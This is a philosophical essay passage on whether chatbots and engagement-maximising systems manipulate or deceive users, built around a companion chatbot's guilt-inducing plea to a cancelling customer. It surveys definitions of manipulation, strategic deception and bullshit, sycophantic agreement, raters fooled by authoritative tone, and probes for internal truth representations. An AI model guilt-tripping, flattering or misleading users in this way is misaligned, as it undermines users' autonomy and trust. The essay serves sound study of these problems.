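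Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt think that manipulation by systems that maximise engagement often has no individual author. As Jongepier and Klenk summarise the three writers' chapter in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, such manipulation is emergent: it resembles collective action, and we cannot trace it to any one person's explicit or implicit intentions. Similarly, a bank run can happen even if no depositor wants the bank to fail.

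Sven Nyholm takes an intermediate, hybrid view, on which technologies can relate to people in manipulation-like ways and teams of humans and technologies can manipulate people. The idea of a team suits the instruction case, where the staff supplied the aim and the model produced the wording. The term "manipulation-like" is less helpful. If it means only that the system does what a manipulator does but without the intention, Nyholm may agree with Pepp and colleagues on every fact and differ only on whether to call it manipulation. Their disagreement would be substantive if the missing intention also meant that the user had less to complain about, but that claim needs a separate argument.

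### Outputs that are there because they work

Pepp and colleagues would rather give up the intention requirement, though they recognize that without it all sorts of harmless things might count as manipulation. In their example, Daniel is three months sober and has recently left a destructive relationship built on drinking. At dinner, he sees someone who looks very like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's appearance has influenced Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but the stranger has not manipulated him.

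In the Cardiff University article, they therefore add a condition: a feature or behaviour is manipulative only if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and this tendency partly explains why it is there. The effect of the stranger's looks on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way. The Instagram algorithm, by contrast, shows people the insurrection videos partly because the videos get them to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to. Joan's presents may well satisfy the condition too.

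A newborn's cry is a harder case. Adults find it almost impossible to ignore, which is presumably part of why it evolved, but hardly anyone thinks newborns manipulate their parents. Pepp and colleagues could reply that parents who pick up a crying baby are doing what they would rationally choose to do. This is usually true, though perhaps less so when the baby has already woken them several times that night.

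Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of machines, and they don't claim that their condition captures what people already mean by the word. The alternative they consider is to go on talking as if machines manipulated us, although machines don't literally do so. They say the practical benefit of changing the concept is that we would stop searching for an engineer with bad intentions and expect companies to take precautions before they release such systems. Christian Tarsney takes a similar approach to deception, which he judges by its effects.

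This resolves the triad, because manipulation requires an intention in the old sense of the word, and content systems manipulate in the new sense. But changing the concept isn't enough to explain what is wrong with the cases it adds. If a guilt trip is wrong because of the guilt-tripper's attitude towards his victim, an algorithm could be manipulative in the new sense without having the feature that makes the guilt trip wrong.

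### The indifference view

Michael Klenk's indifference view keeps something like an attitude while doing without intention. It defines manipulation as purposeful influence that is indifferent to whether it reveals reasons to the person it influences. He explains it most plainly in a blog post, Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Manipulation is never a pure accident, because a manipulative influence is there in order to affect somebody.
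2. An influence can be there in order to affect somebody even if nobody intends it, because that can be its function.
3. We can't recognise manipulation by its goal, by its use of emotion or by the quality of the reasons it offers. Manipulators sometimes have good goals, leave the emotions alone and give excellent reasons.
4. What manipulators lack is a concern with showing people their reasons. They use a method because it works.
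5. So an influence is manipulative if it has the function of affecting someone and the aim of revealing reasons to that person does not explain the choice of method.
6. Some content systems select outputs for their effect on users and for nothing else.
7. So what those systems produce is manipulative, whatever anybody intended.

Klenk illustrates the idea of a function with the "roach motel", a web design that makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. Its function is to keep customers subscribed, and this explains the design even if no individual intended it. Functions can arise without a designer, which answers the objection that an artefact's function, like a corkscrew's, depends on its maker's intentions. Hearts, for example, have functions because organisms with working hearts survived. Training is also a process of selection, and it can give a system's sad pleas the function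 of prolonging conversations.

The step from the third premise to the fourth is less secure. Klenk eliminates several candidates for what makes manipulation distinctive and settles on the one that remains. This works only if there are no other candidates. It also requires manipulation to have a single distinguishing feature, which Cohen denies.

The definition in the fifth premise also seems too broad. A man who buys a suit for a job interview chooses it because it will make a good impression, and a father who sings his daughter a lullaby chooses it because it sends her to sleep. Neither is trying to reveal reasons. Klenk uses the interview example to argue that other definitions of manipulation are too broad, so he needs to explain why his own definition doesn't count it as manipulation.

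Klenk has the beginnings of an answer in a different discussion. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, he considers a case suggested by Nathan Wildman, in which a chess player makes a series of moves on one side of the board so that his opponent will defend the wrong side. Klenk replies that the player has fooled his opponent without manipulating him, because no norm of chess requires players to care whether their opponents recognise their reasons. He could say the same about suits and lullabies. But then indifference is manipulative only where we owe people some concern for their reasons, so the definition contains a moral judgement. To apply it to a chatbot, we would first have to know what the chatbot's maker owes its users.

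#### Careless teachers

The view correctly does not count as a manipulator a teacher who reads accurately from the textbook every day and does not care whether anybody follows. He is indifferent to his pupils' reasons, but he is only trying to get through the hour, not to change what they think, so his influence lacks the purpose that the view requires.

A more ambitious colleague wants the best examination results in the county and will use whatever produces them. Clear explanations happen to work, so he explains things clearly, and his pupils come to understand chemistry. By the fifth premise, he seems to be manipulating them, since he would switch to tricks if tricks raised their marks. Klenk accepts the parallel conclusion about one of Gorin's examples, a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks this will win the election. He says there is a "lingering sense"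 that such a person is acting manipulatively. That may be so with politicians, but it is hard to find any such sense about the chemistry teacher.

Klenk could answer that the school, if not the teacher, chose this kind of teaching because it reveals reasons, and that the lessons should be judged by their function. This answer avoids classing the teacher as a manipulator, but it also means that an influence can have several explanations, and that whether it counts as manipulation depends on which of them we use.

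#### A system tuned to be accurate

Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot only when its answers are true and well supported. The chatbot still doesn't care about anybody's reasons in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't care about anything. If that counts as indifference, every content system meant to affect people is manipulative, however good its answers. Klenk says this result would be unhelpful because it would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses. But if only something capable of caring can be indifferent, no chatbot is manipulative. In a note to the earlier chapter, Klenk admits that he is no longer sure whether the inability to care makes technology manipulative or means it can be neither manipulative nor non-manipulative.

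The functional reading avoids both results. This chatbot's answers take the form they do because that form gives people good evidence. Revealing reasons is part of their function, so they aren't manipulative. The answers of a chatbot trained to prolong conversations are manipulative, even though it has no more mental states than the first. This is probably the best argument for reading the view in terms of functions rather than attitudes.

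In practice, developers can't reward accuracy directly, so they reward what looks accurate to the people who rate the answers. Carroll and colleagues mention a suggestion that chatbots sound authoritative even when they are wrong because an authoritative tone fools the raters. A chatbot might then answer as it does partly because such answers inform people and partly because they impress them. Under Klenk's definition, whether a chatbot manipulates depends on whether the aim of revealing reasons explains its method, and for most real chatbots it will do so to some extent.

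Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating any difference as a sign of indifference. This test works well for the plea, since a chatbot with that aim might have told the woman what she would lose and save by cancelling. But Gorin's politician gives the same speech that an honest candidate would give, so the test would not detect her manipulation, even though it counts as manipulation under Klenk's own definition.

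### Being manipulated without a manipulator

In the 2014 film *Ex Machina*, an android called Ava pretends to be in love with Caleb, a software engineer. He helps her escape, and she then leaves him to die. Klenk argues that we can ask whether Caleb was manipulated without asking whether Ava has intentions. Philosophers have mostly studied what it takes to manipulate, and Klenk thinks that being manipulated needs its own account. He proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way.

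In Othello's case, the injustice is Iago's disregard for his reasons. Klenk says Othello's beliefs would have the same flaw if Iago turned out to be a cyborg. But if a bad dream had made Othello suspect his wife, his mistake would be tragic and nobody would say he had been manipulated. Klenk also argues that injustices don't always need a perpetrator. He borrows an example from Miranda Fricker: women in the 1970s could not make sense of sexual harassment or communicate it to others, because their society had no adequate concept for it. They suffered an injustice even if no particular person was inflicting it. If technology can contribute to injustices similarly, it can leave people manipulated without itself being a manipulator.

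Klenk adds "in the right way" because of cases like one from David Enoch, in which a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar with little but a piano, and she comes to love playing. An injustice led to her passion, but it wasn't manipulated. Klenk's explanation is that she might have developed the passion in similar circumstances without the injustice.

This account does not deal with an ordinary mugging. The injustice directly explains why a man hands over his wallet at knifepoint, since he would not have done so otherwise. But the mugger has coerced him, and Klenk agrees that coercion differs from manipulation. The account has a similar problem with one of Klenk's own examples, Langdon Winner's story of underpasses so low that they kept certain classes of people from reaching desirable places for recreation. Klenk concludes that the city's architecture manipulated those people, but it seems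 more accurate to say it obstructed them, since it affected where they could go rather than how they decided.

The account also poses a problem for anyone who thinks manipulation is a distinct wrong. If an injustice has to come first, that injustice may be the only wrong. And if the injustice is sometimes the manipulation itself, as it seems to be with Iago, the definition is circular. Even if the definition fails, the distinction between manipulating and being manipulated is useful. Someone who thinks that only people with intentions can manipulate could still accept that a chatbot leaves its users manipulated.

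### Intent without a mind

One can also reject the claim that content systems have no intentions, as Carroll and colleagues do in a limited way. They describe incentives, intent, covertness and harm as features that a definition of manipulation might include, but don't defend a single definition.

A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking for incentives with a causal diagram. In the training case, the chatbot's reply affects the woman's mood, her mood affects how long she goes on talking, and longer conversations earn more reward. Because the path from reply to reward runs through her mood, the chatbot has an incentive to influence it. A system may never act on such an incentive, for example because its training was too short. It may also behave manipulatively without one, because the novels and web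 pages it learned from contain many examples of people manipulating each other.

They therefore add intent, which they attribute to a system if we can understand it as engaging in "a reasoning or planning process for how the behaviour impacts some objective". This requirement is meant to separate behaviour that systematically serves an objective from behaviour that occurs by chance. They stress that it implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for making the system safe.

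Intent is difficult to measure. Henry Ashton's basic definition, which draws on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A companion chatbot can observe that the woman is still typing, but it may never find out whether she cancelled her subscription. In that case, it could intend to prolong the conversation but not to keep her as a customer. Kenton and others define an agent roughly as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently, and Carroll and colleagues think this could provide a test for intent. If the woman mentions that sad messages make her leave sooner, a chatbot that carries on pleading has only a habit, while one that switches to jokes, and then to cliffhangers, seems to be planning.

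However, the training process would adapt even if the chatbot itself can't. If sad pleas stopped working on customers in general, another round of training would make the chatbot use them less often. Whether "the system" has intent may depend on whether we mean the chatbot alone or include the process that keeps retraining it.

Carroll and colleagues see a problem with requiring intent, because there is no agreement on how to measure it or how much of it is enough. They also see a problem with leaving it out, because a definition that requires only covert, harmful behaviour that the system had an incentive to perform would include a system that behaves this way once while trying actions at random. Pepp and colleagues' condition seems to solve this second problem, because even if the system had an incentive to produce a random output, the incentive does not explain why the output occurred.

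The remaining features are covertness and harm. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. The guilt trip that made Janice cancel her holiday is a counterexample, since it was open but was neither persuasion nor coercion. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and it isn't obvious which alternative to use. But without a reference to harm, a program that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning might count as manipulating its pupils, since it works by changing their beliefs.

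#### Whether language models have beliefs and intentions

Carroll and colleagues' notion of intent is deliberately minimal, but some people think that language models have beliefs and intentions in a fuller sense. One argument is that we say a dog believes its lead is in the cupboard because this explains and predicts what the dog does, and the same kind of talk often works for chatbots. A second argument is based on what happens inside the models. Carroll and colleagues cite evidence that a language model trained only on written records of a board game developed an internal model of the positions on the board. An internal state that tracks something and guides what the model does is at least a little like a belief. Many chatbots also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these sometimes look like plans.

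Sceptics reply that language models learned from the writing of people who had intentions, so their output would look intentional even if the models had none. The same model can sound heartbroken in one conversation and cheerful in another at the same moment, which makes it hard to say what it wants. A plan that a model writes out might also be imitation, and might not produce the answer that follows it. There is some evidence that language models represent the states of mind of the people whose text they learned from, but Carroll and colleagues note that other researchers dispute it.

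The triad doesn't require an answer to all of this. A chatbot could intend to keep the woman talking without being conscious or having lasting desires, as long as something in it represented her staying and led it to choose the plea for that reason. Whether this happens is an empirical question about particular models. It seems rash to assume that it never does, and equally rash to withhold every accusation of manipulation until we know. This is a good reason to prefer an account like Pepp and colleagues', on which we can condemn the training case either way.

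### The four versions of the plea

The employee who types "I'll be sad without you" has intentions, so the triad poses no problem in his case. But the words alone don't make him a manipulator. Klenk observes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. On the indifference view, the employee manipulates her if he mentions his sadness because it keeps customers, but not if he mentions it because he thinks she would want to know.

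In the instruction case, the people who wrote the instruction intended the plea to keep customers, so we can say that they manipulated the woman even under the strictest version of the intention requirement. Nyholm could say that the staff and the model manipulated her as a team. It makes little difference in this case whether the model had an intention of its own.

The accounts disagree about the training case. On the strict account, which requires a conscious intention to manipulate, no one manipulated the woman. On Baron's view, the firm may have manipulated her, because it wanted longer conversations and did not bother to find out how it was getting them. On Pepp and colleagues' view, the chatbot itself manipulated her, provided the plea tends to keep people who would rationally have chosen to leave. On the functional version of the indifference view, the chatbot manipulated her whether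 or not the plea has that tendency. These last three accounts seem more convincing than the strict one, because the woman did not see a sad message by accident, but because sad messages had worked on other people.

On Pepp and colleagues' account, the chance case resembles that of the stranger who reminded Daniel of his ex, so the chatbot has not manipulated the woman. On the indifference view, the plea in the chance case can't be manipulative either, because it has no purpose. Only Klenk's account of being manipulated allows a different answer. If she is entitled not to be misled about whether anyone will miss her, and she stays because the message misled her, an injustice may explain what she did.

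But cases of pure chance may be rare. A model that was never rewarded for keeping customers can still produce sad goodbyes, because it learned from text in which people beg each other to stay. Some of those people begged because begging works. If the model repeats their words, the power of those words over a lonely reader is part of the plea's history, even though it became part of that history long before chatbots existed. Pepp and colleagues' condition requires only that the effect be part of the explanation, and leaves open how far back the explanation may go.

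## When generated content deceives

If nothing in the model can be sad, "I'll be sad without you" is false, and the simplest complaint about the cancellation example is that the chatbot deceived the woman. If deception accounts for everything wrong in the example, we may not need to count manipulation as a separate wrong. But deception by chatbots is also hard to define, largely because philosophers wrote the usual definition with people in mind.

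James Mahon formulates the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. So a deceiver needs an intention and a belief of his own. Several ordinary chatbot replies fit this definition poorly.

Suppose the woman asks what happens to her saved conversations if she cancels, and the chatbot replies that the firm deletes them within the hour. The firm has no such policy. The model generated this claim because text about cancelling often mentions deletion, and nobody at the firm wanted her to believe it. She has a false belief, but on the traditional definition nobody has deceived her unless the model has beliefs and intentions, which is disputed.

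Or suppose the chatbot replies that forty former customers complained about lost data last year. That is true, but it leaves out the two hundred thousand others who left without trouble. Under the traditional definition, people can deceive with true statements, and an employee who picked out this fact to alarm her would be deceiving her. Here, though, nobody picked it out. It is also unclear which false belief she has acquired, since she may only be more worried than she should be.

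Finally, suppose she comes back after a week away and the chatbot tells her it missed her. If she believes this, she is presumably wrong. But as Klenk argues, people can experience a chatbot's output as if an agent had produced it, even if they don't believe the system is conscious. She may be touched and stay for another hour without having any false belief.

### Tarsney's definition

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) argues that we should hold AI systems to stricter standards than people. As part of this argument, he offers a definition that applies only to AI systems. He thinks such a definition has to meet three requirements.

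A definition of deception has to cover more than false statements. A politician who tells voters that some people may have to pay higher taxes, when he knows that everyone will, has misled them without saying anything false. A news channel does the same if it endlessly reports crimes by members of one group. An earlier proposal, *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), concentrates on false statements. It distinguishes an honest system, which states only what it believes, from a truthful one, which states only what is true, and would require systems to avoid falsehoods that they should have been able to recognise. Users could then protect themselves by asking the system questions such as "Would I change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough, because people reading an advertisement can't ask it questions, unwary users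 won't think to ask, and a capable system might find ways to discourage them.

The definition also has to avoid attributing mental states to the system, partly because such attributions are controversial, but mainly because Tarsney is worried about effects. A system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician is dangerous, he writes, "regardless of what's going on inside its head".

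Tarsney's last requirement is that the standard be subjective. He would compare a person's beliefs with the ones she herself would endorse in better circumstances. If deceiving someone instead meant leading them away from the truth, or from what the evidence supports, then a chatbot that hid a vaccine's side effects so that people would correctly conclude it is safe might not be deceiving them. Whoever trained the chatbot would also have to decide which beliefs are rational.

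He calls these circumstances semi-ideal conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or a choice if:

1. someone has presented her with all the available information relevant to it, and
2. she has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. The conditions are only semi-ideal because the person learns nothing that isn't public, may reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions from what she reads, and has limited time. Philosophers often imagine much better conditions, but Tarsney wants conditions that researchers can approximate with real people to see what they think.

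The standard is what a person would, if fully informed, endorse for herself as she actually is. With all the information, she would have no reason to look anything up, but she might well advise her uninformed self to do so before deciding.

Tarsney then gives separate tests for deception and manipulation:

- A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to leave the person who receives it with a view of that question further from her semi-ideal one, meaning the view she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions.
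- It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to make her act less as she would, under those same conditions, want herself to act.

### The tests in numbers

Suppose a user thinks there is a 60% chance that she will lose her data if she cancels. If she had read everything publicly available about the firm and thought it over, she would put the chance at 5%. The chatbot sends her a message, and her estimate rises to 75%. She is now 70 percentage points from her considered view, up from 55. If the message tends to have this effect, it is deceptive, whether it contains an invented policy or forty true complaints.

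If the message had moved her to 40% instead, it would have passed the test, even though she would be overestimating the risk by a factor of eight. Now suppose the chatbot falsely tells her that no customer has ever lost any data, and she moves to 0%. She is only five points from her considered view, so this lie doesn't count as deceptive if we measure deception by simple subtraction.

The result depends on how we measure distance. For more general cases, Tarsney suggests a standard measure such as Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $q$ is the probability she would endorse and $p$ is the one she has, the divergence of $p$ from $q$ is

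$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

When her belief moves from 60% to 75%, this measure rises from about 0.70 to about 1.13, which agrees with the subtraction. When her belief drops to 0%, the measure becomes infinite, because she has ruled out something she would consider possible on reflection. So the lie is deceptive after all. But the measure isn't symmetrical. If we swap $p$ and $q$, the lie lowers it from about 1.14 to about 0.05, and so no longer counts as deceptive.

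We can deal with the lie better by remembering that a statement is deceptive only with respect to a particular question. The lie may make her view of her own risk more accurate, but it badly misleads her about whether any customer has ever lost data.

The test for manipulation concerns what she does. Suppose the message makes her stay when she would otherwise have cancelled, and under semi-ideal conditions she would think staying was the worse option. Then the message is manipulative as well as deceptive, provided it tends to have this effect. If she cancels anyway, it has deceived her without changing her choice. If she would have endorsed staying for some other reason, perhaps because she enjoys the conversations more than she realises, the message has improved her choice despite giving her a worse belief. A woman who doesn't believe the sad plea but feels too guilty to leave makes a choice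 she wouldn't endorse, even though her beliefs are no worse than before.

These tests depend only on effects, so the plea gets the same verdict in the instruction, training and chance cases. This makes them easy to apply to a firm that can't or won't explain where a message came from. But we can't use them to determine whether the firm treated the woman worse in one case than in another.

### Honest mistakes and other hard cases

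Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that a definition based on effects can't separate deception from error. In his example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she tells John that it is Tuesday and that they will be late for their seminar. John laughs at her but believes her once she shows him the phone. She has moved him away from what he would believe if he had the relevant information, but it seems clear that she made a mistake and didn't deceive him. A chatbot can also mislead someone by mistake. Suppose people on several internet forums have claimed that there is a seahorse emoji, when there isn't one. A model trained on their posts represents the claim internally as true, tells a user that the emoji exists, and links to one of the posts when she asks for a source.

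Thormann acknowledges that Tarsney is defining deceptive statements, not deception in general. We might call a statement deceptive without accusing anyone, roughly as we call water deceptively calm. But a regulator who publishes a list of deceptive chatbots will be accusing the firms on it, and they will want to know whether they are accused of lying or of getting things wrong.

Some definitions try to exclude accidents without mentioning intentions. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, require the system to cause false beliefs systematically. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the sender must benefit, to pick out signals "optimized for making the receiver make wrong predictions". The post's condition is close to Pepp and colleagues' condition for manipulation, that an output's effect must help explain why the output is there. It would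 not count the seahorse answer as deception unless such answers had survived training because confident falsehoods please users.

*ASSERT* (2026) instead describes a way to audit generative AI by comparing a statement with the system's basis for it. A chatbot misrepresents something if it contradicts that basis, or if it presents something as true, verified or settled when the basis doesn't support this. The misrepresentation must also be material, meaning that correcting it would plausibly make a real difference to what the user understands, relies on or decides. By this standard, Mary would not have misrepresented the day, since her phone did show Tuesday. The chatbot might have misrepresented the matter if it presented it as settled when its only basis was a few forum posts.

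Tarsney's test excuses one kind of honest mistake. If all the public evidence is wrong, a chatbot that repeats it leads nobody away from her considered view. But for the same reason, the test can classify a true statement as deceptive. Suppose the firm lost a large amount of customer data last night and has told nobody, and the chatbot truthfully warns the woman. Her considered view, based on public information, is still 5%, so a warning that moves her to 75% fails the test. Tarsney could count the warning as part of the available information, but then he would have to explain why a false warning doesn't count in the same way.

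True statements can also mislead temporarily. If a chatbot begins a message with the forty complaints and ends it with the two hundred thousand customers who had no trouble, the user's estimate will rise before it falls. Tarsney can handle this case easily because he counts output of any length as a "statement", so we can judge the whole message. The case is harder when the second half comes the next day. A tutor may teach a simplified version of a theory in September and correct it in March, but pupils who leave at Christmas will have learned only the simplified version. Whether the September lesson was deceptive seems to depend partly on whether the tutor planned to correct it, which is the kind of fact Tarsney wants to leave out.

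Some people would be wrong even under semi-ideal conditions. A gambler might read everything about probability, think about it for a month, and still believe that a slot machine is "due" to pay out. On this account, a chatbot that talks him out of this belief has deceived him, because it has moved him away from the belief he would endorse, while a chatbot that agrees with him has not. This looks like a serious problem, since people already often complain that chatbots agree too readily.

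However, the problem arises less often than it might seem. If the chatbot changed the gambler's mind with a good explanation, someone could have given him the same explanation under semi-ideal conditions, and he would presumably have accepted it. The problem arises only when the chatbot succeeds through charm or persistence where information and time would fail. It isn't absurd to object to that, even when the gambler ends up with a true belief, although "deceptive" seems the wrong word for it. Tarsney accepts such results because he thinks the alternative is worse. It would in effect optimise chatbots to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators.

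### Notes and labels

The most direct remedy would be to measure how misleading each system is. Researchers would record what people believe before and after using the chatbot, and what they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as possible. Tarsney thinks this is unrealistic on a large scale, because testing one model would take thousands of hours of work and anyone can cheaply produce a new variant. So he proposes two other measures that give people more information instead of banning misleading content.

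One is what he calls defensive systems, AI systems trained to detect misleading output from other systems and add context to it. The woman might see a note under the chatbot's message with the number of customers who cancelled without losing anything. Developers could train such a system by rewarding notes that move people's beliefs towards the ones they reach after a long inquiry. The system could also flag models, companies or political campaigns that regularly mislead people.

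Tarsney's other proposal is "extreme transparency". Some laws already require chatbots to identify themselves as bots. Tarsney would also require disclosure of the exact model variant, the prompt, and the full, unedited output, the last so that a campaign can't quote a trustworthy model selectively. Disclosing the prompt would immediately expose the firm in the instruction case, but not in the training case, because there the prompt would contain nothing about sadness.

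Tarsney acknowledges several difficulties. A defensive system that invents facts is useless, so developers have to solve that problem first. If governments require the notes, people will need strong assurances that the training was politically neutral. It is hard to put a lasting watermark in a short text, and records kept by AI companies help only while a few companies control the models. He is still fairly optimistic, because he thinks it is easier to lead people towards their considered beliefs than away from them. Liars have to keep their stories consistent, for example, and most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets. In 2024 he argued that defensive systems without goals of their own could be useful even against more powerful systems that have goals. In the abstract of the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, Tarsney (2025) no longer makes this claim and considers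 only how far the measures would help.

Both remedies suit deception better than manipulation. A note explaining that the model has no feelings won't help a woman who already knows this and feels guilty anyway. Semi-ideal conditions include time as well as information, so she might benefit more from a rule barring the chatbot from replying to a cancellation until the next morning.

### Four things to be wrong about

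Judith Simon, a philosopher at the University of Hamburg, also drops the requirement of intent, but she classifies deception by what people are wrong about. In the Blog of the APA's *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, she describes these types:

- People may think they are dealing with a human being when they are dealing with a chatbot.
- They may think that an AI system has capacities, such as empathy or consciousness, that it lacks.
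- They may believe false content that someone has made with generative AI, such as a faked video or a scientific paper with invented references.
- They may misunderstand what the software does, for instance by treating a chatbot as a search engine, which finds existing texts, when it produces new ones.

"I missed you" belongs to the second type. Simon mentions ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, whose users attributed empathy to it even when they knew it was a simple program. Simon and Tarsney could disagree about this type. Simon thinks it obvious that current systems have no empathy or consciousness, so anyone who believes otherwise is deceived. By Tarsney's test, a message that encouraged a user to believe her companion had feelings would not deceive her if she still believed this after reading the whole debate.

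Simon gives three reasons for leaving out intent. Deception does the same damage without it, outsiders often can't tell whether it was there, and leaving it out makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She admits that this blurs the difference between being deceived and making a mistake, but defends it by analogy with discrimination. In some legal disputes, a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects on different groups, even if nobody meant to discriminate. This helps people who could never prove their employer's intent.

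The analogy supports holding firms responsible for effects they didn't intend, but it is less clear that we have to call those effects deception to do so. We could say instead that a firm was negligent if it let its chatbot give people false ideas about what the chatbot was. Some of the fourth type also comes from advertising by people, who may have intended to mislead in the ordinary way.

### Bullshit

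Another suggestion is that chatbots produce bullshit rather than lies or honest mistakes. Harry Frankfurt used the word for speech by someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, and that "hallucination" is a misleading name for its errors because it implies that the system is trying to perceive something. They distinguish soft bullshit, which only requires a lack of concern for the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind.

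This describes "I missed you" quite well, since the model produced the sentence without anything checking whether it was true. It also explains why even a correct answer might be objectionable, since a user who trusts a chatbot's dates because they sound authoritative is just lucky if the dates are right.

One reply is that only something capable of caring about the truth can be indifferent to it. Klenk's indifference view faces the same difficulty, although it concerns indifference to people's reasons, not to truth. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called "Bullshit"* avoids the difficulty by claiming only that some output resembles bullshit, and that it appears where models "optimise for sounding right over getting right". In the informal trials it describes, ChatGPT usually changed its later claims after a correction, while DeepSeek often acknowledged the correction and then carried on as before.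 A handful of trials can't establish much about either system, but they suggest that indifference to truth comes in degrees.

A second reply is that developers do reward accuracy to some extent. If training has given a model internal states that track what is true, and these states affect its answers, then its answers aren't completely indifferent to the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that the model has these states because they help it produce convincing text. But a student who learns history only to pass an exam still knows some history, and we wouldn't call all his answers bullshit.

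### Looking inside the model

Several researchers have returned to something like the traditional definition. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) had already distinguished strategic deception, in which a system that can produce true output produces false output when it has an incentive to. According to Thormann, a 2025 paper by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda goes further and requires the system to have beliefs. They also exclude learned reflexes. An opossum that plays dead when frightened makes predators believe something false, but it need not be trying to make them believe anything.

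Thormann wants to capture this without claiming that models have minds. He introduces g-beliefs and g-desires ("g" for "generalized"), which are any internal states that together produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the system g-desires if what it g-believes is true. The two must also combine flexibly, so that the same g-desire leads to different behaviour when the g-belief changes. A thermostat qualifies, unlike a table, because it has a temperature reading and a target that can vary separately.

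A system strategically deceives someone, on Thormann's definition, if and only if:

1. its behaviour causes her to believe something false, or keeps her from believing the truth;
2. the system g-believes the truth about the matter; and
3. the behaviour results from a g-desire that she have the false belief (or lack the true one), together with a g-belief that the behaviour will achieve this.

The seahorse answer fails the second condition. A thermostat can't deceive anyone either, since it has no states about what people believe. If the chatbot in the training case produces a sad plea every time someone mentions cancelling, it is more like the opossum than a liar. It would be a better candidate for deception if it adjusted its story to each user's suspicions.

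Whether any current model meets these conditions is an empirical question. Researchers can feed a model true and false sentences, record the activity inside it, and train a small program, called a probe, to tell from that activity which sentences were true. In one experiment that Thormann describes, researchers instructed models either to answer honestly or to lie. When they replaced the late-stage activity of a lying model with activity from an honest run, the model gave honest answers. In another, probes could identify both what was true and what a character in a story believed. Thormann thinks this evidence is suggestive but insufficient. It does not show that a model represents the effect of its own answer on the user's beliefs and gives the answer because of that effect. He suggests looking for such a representation at the end of a deceptive answer, then checking whether interfering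 with it makes the model worse at deceiving.

Thormann agrees with Tarsney that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever happens inside it, but claims that systems with these internal states are likely to be more dangerous, because they can tailor a falsehood to the person they are talking to. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that such a system wrongs anybody. A simple program trained to bluff at a board game could meet his conditions, and nobody would blame it.

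### Where deception and manipulation separate

Jones and Bergen define deception as manipulation that works by causing false beliefs, which makes all deception a kind of manipulation. Belohrad holds instead that all manipulation is deception. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* argues against both positions. Two earlier examples also count against them. The man who lies to a stranger about the market just to get away from him deceives without obviously manipulating, and the teenager who nags for a phone manipulates without causing any false belief.

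A more surprising claim is that someone can intentionally cause a false belief by manipulation and still not deceive. Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, defends it with cases like these:

- A drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers come to believe, falsely, that they are stronger than a rival's identical orange pills.
- A homeowner makes her house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate what it is worth.
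- A shop advertises a discount for cash, while its neighbour advertises an equivalent surcharge for credit cards. Customers wrongly conclude that the first shop is cheaper.

A pill has to be some colour, and blue isn't a false colour. The buyers saw and smelled the house as it was, and the shopkeeper's sign is accurate. Cohen concludes that none of these cases involves deception, because deceiving people means convincing them of a falsehood by communicating it to them. Suggesting the falsehood is enough. Kant's example is a man who packs his suitcase in view of others so that they will think he is leaving. Packing a suitcase conveys "I am going on a journey", whereas the colour blue doesn't convey "our pills are stronger".

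Cohen explains the difference between deception and manipulation by how each works. A deceiver gives false information to a person whose judgement is working normally, while a manipulator makes her judgement work badly, for instance by giving her so many true details that she misunderstands them. A manipulator can also use a falsehood. In Cohen's example, A tells B something so implausible that B doesn't believe it on A's word. But B reasons that A wouldn't dare to say it unless it were true, and so believes it, as A planned.

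The same distinction applies to chatbot design. Some chat programs show three pulsing dots before a message appears. By convention the dots mean that someone is typing, so if they make a user think a person is there, they are deceptive in the same way as the suitcase. A warm voice might lead her to think that the system cares about her, but a warm tone is not a statement, so on Cohen's view it can manipulate her without deceiving her.

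Anyone who accepts the traditional definition can reply that the drug company deceived its customers, since it intended them to believe something false and they did. Cohen would say that this ignores how the company did it. But his distinction between false information and bad judgement isn't sharp, because a customer who takes the blue colour as a sign of strength has both been given misleading evidence and reasoned badly about it.

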